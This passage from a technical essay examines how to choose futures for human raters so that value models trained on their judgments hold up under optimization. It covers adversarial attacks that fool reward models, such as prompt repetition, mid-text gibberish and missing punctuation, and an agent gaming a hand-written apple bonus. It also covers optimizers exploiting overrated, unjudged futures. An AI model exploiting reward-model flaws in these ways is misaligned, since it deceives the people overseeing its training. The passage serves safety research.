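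The study doesn't show how much the 200 optimized clips contributed, because none of its four baselines replaced them with random ones. Performance stopped improving at about 250 curves, so more judgments of the same kind would probably not have helped. Rahtz and colleagues mostly blamed the remaining failures on the generator, which sometimes made apples appear and disappear.

Random clips can contain little information about the task. Only about 10 of the 500 showed the agent eating an apple. A version of ReQueST that used good, unsafe and neutral labels instead of curves had to learn the goal from those clips, and its agent barely managed to eat one apple.

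Three details of this experiment matter for other kinds of futures. One is that the contractors were told to draw zero if the video became too blurry to follow. This recorded "can't tell" as neutral, whereas Christiano and colleagues had left out pairs that raters could not compare. Because neutral ranks above bad, a value model trained this way may score a future that nobody can make sense of higher than one that people dislike.

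Another is that the search for queries did not maximize quite the same thing as the agent. The curves rewarded being near an apple, so the researchers added a hand-written bonus for eating one, which the agent received when the predicted value rose above a threshold and then dropped suddenly. The agent sometimes collected the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, and turning back. The search for high-value clips maximized the predicted value without the bonus, so it did not target this behavior. A search has to maximize exactly what an agent will maximize in order to show what the agent will exploit.

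The third is more encouraging. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording in which the agent fell or touched a block and repeated the whole process, the agents were about as safe as before. Contractors gave the lowest score whenever the agent came too close to the edge, so the value model could learn to steer agents away from falls even though the generator had been trained on no examples of them. This works only when the approach to the danger is visible. Rahtz and colleagues give the contrasting case of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where nothing is wrong until the grip opens.

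### Letting people or language models propose futures

Later work kept the learned simulator but changed how it is used to produce queries. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) used one to generate pairs of clips for raters to compare. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues dropped the search in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026). Instead, a person plays the racing game inside the simulator for a few minutes, sometimes driving badly on purpose, and the queries are random excerpts from these drives.

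They compared this with ReQueST in the same game, using human labels for both. ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip. Its safest value model used 75 clips, so the rater spent about four hours waiting, while playing the game took five minutes. The clips from human play were also more varied, scoring 25.6 on a diversity measure compared with 14.4 for ReQueST. The resulting agent scored higher than ReQueST's, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and the two left the road about equally often.

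ReQueST reached a few kinds of situations that the human player had not. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that these were probably rare cases the agent did not need to prioritize. That seems reasonable for a racing game, but less so for a value model that will guide a strong optimizer. A person exploring a simulator will also try only the dangers they can think of. Kazantzidis and colleagues also propose starting with human play, then running a few rounds of search to fill the gaps.

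*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates the surroundings as well as the behavior, something like what Mindermann and colleagues had hoped for. It draws plausible value functions from the current belief, keeps a varied subset, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then selects the pair of trajectories with the highest expected information gain. An outer search repeats this in different environments, for example with the objects on a table rearranged, and keeps the environment that yields the most informative pair.

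In one study, 25 people each answered six queries per task. When a robot had to carry a cup without passing over electronics, the typical correlation between the learned values and the intended ones was 0.97 with *CRED*, 0.75 with random movements in random environments, and 0.51 with queries based on the robot's current best guess in a fixed environment. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but *CRED* did significantly better than both alternatives on a delivery task. Participants were told what to prefer, so the study measured how well the queries conveyed a known goal.

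The study also supports the suspicion that tests with simulated raters understate the value of realism. In simulated deliveries, random movements in random environments compared well with *CRED*. With human raters, the random movements had a correlation of 0.57, against 0.78 for *CRED*, and participants found them harder to compare. A random path may give plenty of information to a program that reads its features directly, even though a person sees only a robot wandering about.

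Language models can propose futures too. In *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote programs that moved a simulated robot in varied ways, to provide useful comparisons before the robot had learned anything. Once the raters, which were also AI models, clearly preferred one trajectory, a language model made a minimal edit intended to reverse the preference, such as a small delay in closing the gripper. Removing the initial programs slowed early learning, and removing the edits lowered final performance.

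Minimal edits would work well for written futures. A rater could compare a town of happy people with the same town in which the people are dolls, or an operation with consent and the same operation without it. Since everything else stays the same, the rater's answer shows how much the changed detail matters to them. But *PRIMT* kept an edit only if a language model confirmed that it made the trajectory worse. The most useful edits to ask human raters about are those where people might disagree with the language model, and that filter would remove them.

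### Stronger generators and what they leave out

Video generators have improved greatly since 2022. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a system that edits a photograph of a robot's workspace, for example to add a hazard, and generates video of what the robot would do there. A language model kept only the scenarios that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. Some of the unsafe behavior in the videos also occurred when the team recreated the scenes with real objects. In more than 1,600 real trials, the system ranked robot policies accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

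The team used the videos to test robots, not to train a value model. The same method could supply queries about dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. But *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey, warns that current models can produce convincing futures in which actions have the wrong effects. Even if a rater judged such a future soundly, the value model would attach that judgment to an action that wouldn't lead to it.

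In simulated experiments on a human–robot system, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found signs that generated queries became more informative as the generator became more accurate in the regions that mattered for people's preferences. The value model must also be flexible enough to learn from the answers. With the same kind of queries, a flexible value model kept improving, but the error rate of one that could only add up weighted features never fell below 10%.

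Every generator also has futures it doesn't produce, so raters never judge them. Some of these gaps are deliberate. Google DeepMind filtered unsafe content out of the data for its video model. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) tests whether video models weaken or suppress unsafe behavior when instructed to show it, and counts this as a sign of trustworthiness. Suppressing unsafe content is sensible for a public product, but it defeats the aim of showing raters the worst futures, because a generator that turns every attack into a near miss leaves raters only near misses to judge.

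Text generators have similar gaps. When Zhang and colleagues generated the value conflicts for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, the language models refused many requests that touched on sensitive topics. More than 410,000 scenarios remained after the researchers discarded refusals and incomplete attempts, and different generators produced different mixes of topics. Using several generators would fill some of the gaps, and recording refused requests would show where others are, so that people could write those futures themselves.

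### Futures of a whole society

Much of ReQueST carries over to written accounts of how a society might turn out. A language model can serve as the generator, and the four aims require only a value model that scores text and a measure of distance between texts. Gradient ascent is hard to apply to text, but Reddy and colleagues note that other search methods can replace it. The software could draft a thousand futures, keep those that best serve an aim, have the language model rewrite them, and repeat.

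The realism penalty carries over less well to written accounts, because a language model's $\log p$ measures how predictable the wording is and falls with every word. If each word lowers it by 2 on average, a 200-word account has a $\log p$ of about −400 and a 400-word account about −800. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the longer account is penalized about 40 points more, however plausible its events are. Dividing $\log p$ by the number of words would correct for length but would still penalize unusual wording. A separate judgment of whether the account is clear and consistent would be closer to what raters need.

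We also can't test the generator as Google DeepMind did with its robots, because we don't have 1,600 societies to compare with its predictions. This limitation matters less if the value model scores outcomes than if it scores plans. A rater can judge a society without rent control or one without prisons even if the story of how it came about is wrong. But a planner would still need accurate predictions of which actions lead to which society.

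ReQueST also has raters judge every step, which assumes that steps can be judged separately. This caused a problem for Rahtz and colleagues even in a task about eating apples. Their value model took a single frame as input, so it could not distinguish a spot where the agent had just eaten an apple from one where there had never been any. Similarly, a picture of an empty valley could show a nature reserve or the aftermath of an expulsion, so a query about a society would have to include the relevant history.

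Even with the history, raters may not be able to judge what they see. Reddy and colleagues give the example of managing a public transit system, where the effects of decisions are too spread out for a person to evaluate. They suggest combining ReQueST with methods in which AI systems help people evaluate such effects. Rahtz and colleagues add that future AI systems may find ways to tamper with their rewards because people can't recognize them as tampering.

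The search for high predicted value can make this worse. If the value model gives a lower score to any account that mentions that the happy figures are dolls, a search for the highest-scoring account will tend to leave that fact out. The rater then reads about a cheerful district, approves of it, and confirms the value model's mistake. One precaution is to start from a fixed list of facts, such as who is conscious, who consented and who can leave, and require every account to state them all. The search could then vary the facts but not hide them. As with the toy space, the designer would still have to think of the right facts to list.

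## Searching for futures the model rates too highly

It makes sense to ask raters about futures whose predicted value is high but whose true value may be low, because an optimizer may bring about a terrible future that the value model overrates. This error is more dangerous than underrating a good future, which only leads the optimizer to choose another.

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 futures, and the value model overrates ten bad ones so much that they all rank in its top 20. Raters shown 20 random futures have a 2% chance of seeing any of the ten, but raters shown the model's top 20 will see all of them.

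Nobody can rank every possible future by score, so designers use two methods to find futures near the top of the ranking. In adversarial search, they train or steer a generator to produce futures that the value model gets wrong. ReQueST's queries about the futures with the highest predicted value were a simple version of this. In on-policy querying, they ask raters about the futures the current optimizer produces, and ask again once the optimizer has changed.

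### Training a policy to attack a value model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that fool a value model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the value model under attack (the target) and a second value model for comparison. The researchers put both on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $R_1$ is the target's score for a response and $R_2$ is the second model's, the attacker's reward is

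$$R_{\text{adv}} = R_1-\lambda R_2 \quad \text{if } R_1 > T$$

and something much lower otherwise. The threshold $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, which come from the language model before any optimization. A successful attack therefore has to look better than average to the target and bad to the second model.

The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. To see why it has to be large, suppose one response scores 3 with the target and 1 with the second model, and another scores 0.5 and −1. The plain gap is larger for the first response (2 against 1.5), but both models rate that response well and differ only in how well. With $\lambda = 10$, the first response gets a reward of −7 and the second gets 10.5, so the attacker learns to write responses like the second. In a test by Bukharin and colleagues, weighting the two models equally cut the success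 rate from 93% to 16%. Removing the threshold cut it to zero.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. **Attack.** Reinforcement learning trains the attacker on the reward above, and the researchers save the responses it writes along the way.
2. **Filter.** They keep a response if the target scores it above $T$ and its weighted gap, $R_1-\lambda R_2$, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If the gaps of ordinary responses follow a bell curve, only about one in 40 would pass the second test.
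3. **Retrain.** Each surviving response becomes the loser in a new comparison against an ordinary response that the target scored above average. The researchers add about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original human judgments and train a new value model from scratch.
4. **Repeat.** They attack the new value model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

The first measure of success used a large value model in place of human judgment. An attack succeeded if the target scored the response above average and the large model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The trained attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Optimizing against the target for three times as long as usual succeeded on 1.3%, and swapping words for synonyms never succeeded. Most of the over-optimized responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

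They then attacked three leading value models and had four people judge 50 pairs for each method. An attack succeeded here if the target model and the judge preferred different responses. The last two columns show how often AI judges confirmed the trained attacker's successes.

| Target | Synonym swaps (people) | Over-optimization (people) | Trained attacker (people) | Trained attacker (DeepSeek-R1) | Trained attacker (Llama 405B) |
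|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each target model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so a designer cannot fix a new value model by using a list of an old model's failures.

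The experiments also help explain why disagreement predicted errors so poorly in Gleave and Irving's test. The weighted gap between the two models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's responses. Disagreement may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary futures but a good one when it is extreme.

### Labels that no person checked

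No rater judged the new comparisons used in training. Bukharin and colleagues labeled a response as the loser if it passed the filter, and justified this by the attack's high success rate. But people confirmed only 83% and 79% of the attacks on the two larger models. If the researchers had trained on those pairs, roughly one label in five would have been wrong or doubtful.

An AI judge is not a safe substitute for human judges. Llama 405B confirmed 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool the AI judges too.

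The wrong labels would also all err in the same direction, against unusual futures. The filter treats a response as bad if it is unusual and the second model rates it poorly. This is usually right for chatbot answers, since an answer with no punctuation, for example, is rarely a good one. It is more worrying for futures, because some of the best ones may be unlike anything in the training data. Automatic labels would teach the value model to rate those futures too low, much as the cautious robot in *Inverse Reward Design* avoided an unfamiliar pot of gold.

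It would be better to have people judge the futures the search finds. A thousand comparisons at ten minutes each take 167 hours, or about a month of one rater's time. This is feasible because the search has already discarded nearly every future that isn't worth asking raters about.

### Using the value model to find its own mistakes

Training a new attacker for every round is expensive. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid this by using the value model itself to steer a language model one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word). They call the method REFORM. To find overrated responses, they start with a language model trained on human preferences with every answer reversed, so that it tends to write what people would reject. At each step, they take its five most likely next words and choose

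$$\arg\max_{w}\;\big[\,r(\text{text so far}+w)+\alpha\log \pi^-(w)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the value model's score, $\pi^-(w)$ is the probability that the reversed language model gives to the word $w$, and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. The result should be a bad response with a high score. If it scores above the response that people originally preferred, it counts as a failure. Conversely, an ordinary language model steered toward low scores finds good responses that the value model underrates.

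The label again comes from the procedure, because a response counts as bad if a model trained to write bad responses wrote it. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether sampled responses belonged to the intended class. Pathmanathan and Huang note that a round of human judgments could improve the labels, but they used the automatic ones to save money.

They generated variants of the 5% of training comparisons that the value model already predicted most confidently, reasoning that these influence training most. In one dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, this raised the number of comparisons from 42,537 to 46,790. A rival method, which creates extra comparisons by mixing responses from different prompts, used 340,296.

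The search was better at finding good responses with low scores than random edits or asking a large language model for variants along listed attributes. It was only about as good as those baselines at finding bad responses with high scores, which an optimizer would exploit. When the search could choose from ten words instead of five, it found more of these bad responses, but the text was less readable. ReQueST had the same trade-off between realistic and informative queries.

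After retraining the models, the researchers distorted test responses by padding them or by capitalizing, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, the new value models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, although they did slightly worse with capital letters. Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45% in the version published at a computational linguistics conference in 2026. On 512 undistorted comparisons, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. These drops amount to three and nine extra mistakes, which could easily be due to chance.

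Retraining from scratch was important. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead trained the existing value model further on the new comparisons alone, its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. A designer who corrects a few overrated futures should therefore keep the old judgments in the training set.

One of their examples shows how narrow a correction can be. The prompt asks how to steal someone's personal data. The response that people preferred scored 3.4, the one they rejected scored 2.8, and a version full of misspellings scored 6.0. The correction teaches the value model that the misspelled version is worse than the preferred one. But all three responses explain how to steal data, so it doesn't lower the score of clear instructions for theft.

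### Benefits and costs of adversarial training

Adversarial training mainly delays the point at which an optimizer starts to exploit the value model. With value models from Bukharin and colleagues' method, a language model kept improving over its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary value models, but its best performance was only slightly higher. The two rounds of adversarial training also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU hours.

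About 1,000 adversarial examples worked best in their tests, and adding more made the final language model worse, probably because the examples were too alike. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Language models trained with value models that had undergone adversarial training drifted less from their starting point, and an AI judge preferred their responses. But raising the strength of that training from medium to high did not significantly increase the judge's preference any further, and the high-strength value model predicted ordinary comparisons worse than one with no adversarial training.

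### Asking again as the optimizer moves

On-policy querying needs no attacker, because the optimizer already searches for futures the model rates highly. In deep reinforcement learning, the method goes back to Christiano and colleagues, whose raters compared clips of the agent's behavior throughout training. Using simulated raters, the researchers tested their design by removing one part at a time.

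In one test, they chose queries at random from the current clips instead of by ensemble disagreement. The results were mixed, and on some tasks choosing by disagreement had made performance worse. In another test, they asked every query at the start of training, which led to the poor results in Pong described earlier. Together these tests suggest that the timing of the queries mattered more than which of the available clips they chose.

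A beginner at Pong rarely wins a point, so early clips rarely show winning play. As the player improves, it reaches situations that no rater has judged.

Christiano and colleagues also asked fewer queries as training went on. When the system had twice as much experience, they asked queries half as often, so they asked about as many between hours 1 and 2 as between hours 50 and 100. This gave them a reasonable value model early on and left some queries for situations that came up later.

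Asghari and colleagues also tested updating the language model after every 25,600 answers. This worked better than never updating it, but not as well as updating it after every 64. Retraining from scratch every 64 answers would take far too much computing, so that version makes a small adjustment to both models each time.

However, earlier versions of this continual method improved for a while and then collapsed, even though new judgments kept arriving. Adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented the collapse.

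Some researchers update the value model on the optimizer's latest output without asking raters. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use a value model to score a group of current responses, label those above the expected score for the prompt as good and those below it as bad, and then train the value model on these labels. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also reports quite limited gains from a method of this kind, mainly because the labels come from the original value model's scores.

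Wang and colleagues give a good argument for asking about these responses. They prove that under certain assumptions, mainly that optimization exposes the value model's errors, a small step toward higher predicted value is also a step toward responses the value model handles worse. But labels from the value model reinforce its confident mistakes, as majority votes did in the math experiments. If it scores the district of smiling dolls far above average, it will learn to score that district even higher.

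### Coverage relative to a policy

Asking about the optimizer's own choices takes far fewer queries than covering the whole space of futures, and reinforcement learning theory has a way to measure the difference. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that a policy produces future $y$, and let $\mu(y)$ be the probability of drawing $y$ when choosing futures for raters. The concentrability coefficient, in its simplest form, is

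$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

$C$ is the largest factor by which any future is more common under the policy than among the judged futures. If $C = 10$, no future is more than ten times as common under the policy, so the value model's average squared error on the policy's futures is at most ten times its average squared error on the judged ones.

Suppose an optimizer in the toy space of 3.5 billion futures is equally likely to pick any of the 48,510 that score 15 or more. If raters judge random futures, $C$ is about 72,000. To guarantee an average squared error of 1 on the optimizer's choices, the value model would need an average squared error of 1/72,000 on random futures. If raters instead judge futures drawn from those 48,510, $C$ is 1, and an average squared error of 1 on the judged futures is enough.

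Covering every possible policy is much harder. The toy space has 3.5 billion policies that each always produce one particular future. However the designer spreads the queries, $C$ is at least 3.5 billion for one of them. The coverability coefficient, which *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is the lowest worst-case $C$ that any fixed dataset could reach. On-policy querying avoids the problem by not fixing the dataset in advance. If half of the judged futures come from the current policy, $C$ for that policy cannot exceed 2.

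Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this idea to bound how much an optimizer loses by trusting a value model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the value model's average squared error on futures from the reference policy, and let $C$ be the largest coefficient for any policy within the optimizer's limit on KL divergence. Compared with the best policy, the loss in true value (after subtracting the KL penalty) is at most proportional to

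$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The KL limit restricts the optimizer to some policies, so the judged futures need to cover only those. Song and colleagues prove that some popular methods, which train a language model directly on old comparisons without a separate value model, need comparisons that cover every policy.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small $C$, though. Suppose the reference policy produces the doll district in one future out of a million, and the optimized policy produces it in one out of ten but otherwise behaves the same. The divergence is only about 1.1, but the doll district is 100,000 times as common. Song and colleagues show that $C$ can grow exponentially with the divergence.

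Covering the best policy is also not enough. Raters might judge the free clinic thoroughly, but an optimizer that overrates the dolls will still build them. According to Song and colleagues, earlier work showed that covering only the best policy can suffice if the optimizer is explicitly pessimistic about unfamiliar futures. They conjecture that a KL penalty alone isn't pessimistic enough. The judged futures therefore need to cover those the optimizer actually pursues, including the ones it pursues by mistake.

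A finer definition takes into account what the value model can infer from one future about another. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives a version for comparisons:

$$C = \max_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[\Delta_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\mu}\big[\Delta_r(y,y')^2\big]}}$$

(or zero if the ratio is negative). Here $\Delta_r(y,y')$ is the error that a candidate value function $r$ makes about the gap in value between two futures, and $\pi'$ is a baseline policy. The coefficient is large if some candidate makes small errors on the judged pairs but large errors on the policy's futures.

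This can make the task much easier. If value in the toy space is a sum over features, and every candidate has that form, then a candidate that gets all the gaps right among the 81 futures of the orthogonal array also gets them right among all 3.5 billion. But it can also make the task impossible. Soares's second function, which counts happy-looking things, makes no errors on futures without imitations. If the dataset contains only such futures, the denominator is zero for that function, and $C$ is infinite for any policy that produces enough dolls.

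### Reweighting old judgments

Collecting new judgments after every change is slow and costs money, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. They give each old comparison a weight that reflects how likely the current policy would be to produce the same pair:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(B)}$$

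A comparison between two responses has a weight of nine if the current policy is three times as likely as the original one to write each response, and a weight of one-ninth if it is a third as likely. The value model then trains again on the weighted comparisons.

Reweighting helps when the value model is too simple to be right everywhere. With equal weights, the model is fitted to the original policy's responses, and even unlimited data from that policy won't give the best fit to the new policy's responses. The new weights make the model more accurate on responses the policy writes now, but less accurate on those it no longer writes.

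Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the weighted value model becomes as accurate on the current policy's responses as any model in its class. But the bound on its error grows in proportion to the largest weight, which plays the same role as $C$. If the largest weight rises from 1 to 10, the same guarantee requires roughly 100 times as many judgments.

In tests on summarizing Reddit posts, a small language model trained in the usual way beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to a larger value model that stood in for people. After two more rounds of reweighting and training, it won 73.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the judgments, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

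Reweighting may account for less than half of the improvement. The method also changes the KL penalty so that each round keeps the policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with one run per variant, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after one round of reweighting and 71.7% after two.

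The weights were also very mild in practice. Raw weights for long texts can be extremely large or small, which makes training unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. This turns a raw weight of $10^{43}$ into about 1.1.

More fundamentally, reweighting cannot add a judgment that nobody made. If no old comparison includes the dolls, no choice of weights will add them. Reweighting can get more out of old judgments with little extra effort between rounds of on-policy queries, but it can't replace those queries.

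### Errors that survive the search

When an attack stops working, the designer learns only that the model resists that attack. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attacks no longer worked, but every attacker started from the same eight-billion-parameter language model and was trained on the same kind of reward. A different starting model might produce responses that theirs never would. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that generating every possible failure may be infeasible, and they don't claim that their value model is robust in general.

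A stronger optimizer may later find overrated futures that a weaker search missed. Suppose one candidate future in 10,000 is terrible but gets the highest score. Best-of-100 selection picks it about 1% of the time, so 50 on-policy queries have only a 39% chance of showing it to a rater. If the team later switches to best-of-10,000, the optimizer will pick it 63% of the time.

The designer can prepare for this by searching harder than the later optimizer will. The top scorer among 100,000 candidates is almost certain to be the terrible future, and finding it and asking raters about it takes only computing time and one query. But the designer has to know roughly how powerful the optimizer will be, and reinforcement learning can reach futures that the original generator would almost never produce.

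Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss responses that every value model wrongly rates highly. The attacker's reward actually steers it away from such responses. If both models give the dolls a score of 3, then with $\lambda = 10$ the attacker's reward for producing them is 3 − 30 = −27, while its reward for a dull response that both models score at 0.1 is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9.

Optimizing against the target alone can still find errors the target shares with other models, as ReQueST's search for high predicted value could. But optimizing against the target alone is less efficient, since people confirmed only about a fifth of the errors it proposed in tests on leading value models. A designer could therefore split the query budget between the two searches, as long as people supply the labels, because automatic labels based on disagreement would miss the shared errors.

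On-policy queries can also come too late. The raters in 2017 watched clips of what the system had already done. That was harmless in a video game, which can be restarted. Even so, in the Atari experiments Christiano and colleagues trained the value model on a set of comparisons before the player began to learn, to reduce the chance that the player would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained value model. Outside a simulator, the first bad choice may be irreversible. If the town's system has already cleared a neighborhood to make room for the dolls, a rater's disapproval will improve the value model too late to save the neighborhood.

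The alternative is to have raters review what the optimizer proposes before anyone carries it out, such as the winning plan in best-of-N selection. The rater needs an accurate account of what the plan would lead to, and the review fails for futures that look good only because they deceive the rater. At ten minutes a plan, a system that makes a thousand choices a day would need 167 hours of rating every day. The team would therefore have to reserve reviews for choices that can't be undone, and would need to know in advance which ones those are.

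## What an optimizer finds among unjudged futures

However well a team chooses its queries, some futures will remain unjudged, and an optimizer can pick them. It tends to pick the ones that the value model overrates, even if the model underrates futures as often as it overrates them.

Suppose three futures are equally good, and each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest prediction will be about 0.85 points too high on average. With 30 such futures, it will be about 2 points too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if the estimates have no overall bias.

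### A million futures

The effect is much larger when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose the true values of a million futures follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters have judged 99% of the futures, and the value model's error on these has a standard deviation of 1. On the unjudged 1%, its error has a standard deviation of 3. Assume the errors also follow bell curves with an average of 0, and are independent of each other and of the true values.

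If $V$ is a future's true value and $X$ is the error, the predicted value is $u = V + X$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the true value to expect behind a prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid u] = \mu_V + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,(u-\mu_V-\mu_X)$$

$\mu$ is an average and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from true value. It is 1/2 for the judged futures and 1/10 for the unjudged ones.

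| | Judged futures | Unjudged futures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the predictions | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Highest prediction, in standard deviations above average | 4.86 | 3.85 |
| Predicted value of the best-looking future | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| Its expected true value | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The optimizer takes the unjudged future because 12.2 is more than 6.9, and gets about a third of the value it could have had.

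Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate as $\sigma_X\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,m_N$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction above and $m_N$ is the expected highest of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. This comes to 3.4 points for the judged futures and 11.0 for the unjudged ones.

Judging more futures at random helps little. Even if raters had judged all but 100 futures (99.99% of the pool), one of those 100 would still have the highest prediction about three times in four. Judging the futures with the highest predictions works much better. Only about 150 of the 10,000 unjudged futures have higher predictions than any judged future. If judging those 150 made their errors as small as those of the other judged futures, the future with the highest prediction would usually be a judged one worth about 3.4.

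Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates before choosing. Here, this halves the predictions for judged futures and divides those for unjudged futures by ten. The judged future is then chosen, with an adjusted estimate of 3.4 against 1.2 for the unjudged one. But the designer has to know which predictions are unreliable and by how much, and can't learn this from the value model's output in a blind spot.

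The winner's score is also poor evidence of how well things will turn out. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) showed that a model can predict large benefits that don't exist. This can happen even when the model is accurate and well calibrated, the historical data come from random assignment, and the analysts use separate data to choose a policy and to evaluate it.

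### When a harder search gives a worse result

If the optimizer looks at only a random part of the pool, it can do better than if it looks at all of it. The table gives averages for the same million futures:

| Futures searched | Predicted value of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.2 | 1.2 |

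About one in a hundred random futures is unjudged. In a sample of a hundred, that one seldom has the highest predicted score, but in a sample of ten thousand, one of the hundred or so unjudged futures usually does. The true value of the top-scoring future peaks when the optimizer searches a few hundred futures and then falls, but nobody could tell this from the predicted scores, which keep rising. The true value recovers slightly in the largest searches because, among unjudged futures, a higher score still means a slightly better future.

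In every row, the winner is better than an average future. That can change if the unjudged futures are worse than the value model predicts. Suppose its predictions for them average 0, but their true average is −2. The best-looking one still scores 12.2, but by the formula it is worth 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. Its worth is negative whenever the unjudged futures are, on average, more than 1.2 points worse than predicted.

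The result can be bad even if the model correctly predicts that the unjudged futures are worse on average. Suppose their true and predicted values both average −4. The highest prediction among them is 8.2, which is still above 6.9. The true value of that future is about −2.8, worse than 99.7% of the judged futures.

Unjudged futures are plausibly worse on average than judged ones. Many of them are unjudged because they are unlike anything that has happened, and most drastic changes to a functioning society would probably make it worse.

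### Heavier tails and related errors

The bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that the value model is exactly right about 9,999 of the unjudged futures and overrates the last one by 300 points. The standard deviation of the error is still 3, but the optimizer picks the overrated future, which is on average no better than one picked at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If such errors are independent of true value, and true value has much thinner tails, then selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns the expected true value of the selected futures to the average. (The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails.) If the errors have thin enough tails and true value has no upper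 limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit.

A penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve this. Suppose the reference policy produces a future overrated by 1,000 points once in a million times. A policy that produces it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves the same, gains 10 points of predicted value with a divergence of about 0.08. If another future is overrated by a million points and comes up once in a trillion times, producing it once in 100,000 times gains the same 10 points with a divergence of only 0.00015. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any predicted value with almost no divergence and no gain in true value.

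The evidence so far suggests that value models don't have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models' scores for tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot, and most of the distributions looked roughly like bell curves. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. The best they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and add less than 0.03 points. But they could search only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts, so they can't rule out heavier tails.

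The other assumption, that errors are independent, is less realistic. Errors shared across futures are sometimes harmless. If one error shifted the scores of all 10,000 unjudged futures by the same amount, the value model would still rank them correctly among themselves. They would beat the judged futures only about 16% of the time, and the winner would then be the truly best of them, worth about 3.9.

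An optimizer does worse when errors depend on true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the errors average zero at every level of true value, but only middling futures, worth between −1 and 1, have any error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling futures. The optimizer ends up with a future worth no more than 1 however hard it searches, even though much better ones exist. Soares's dolls are a more extreme case because adding dolls both raises the predicted value and lowers the true value.

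### Measured curves

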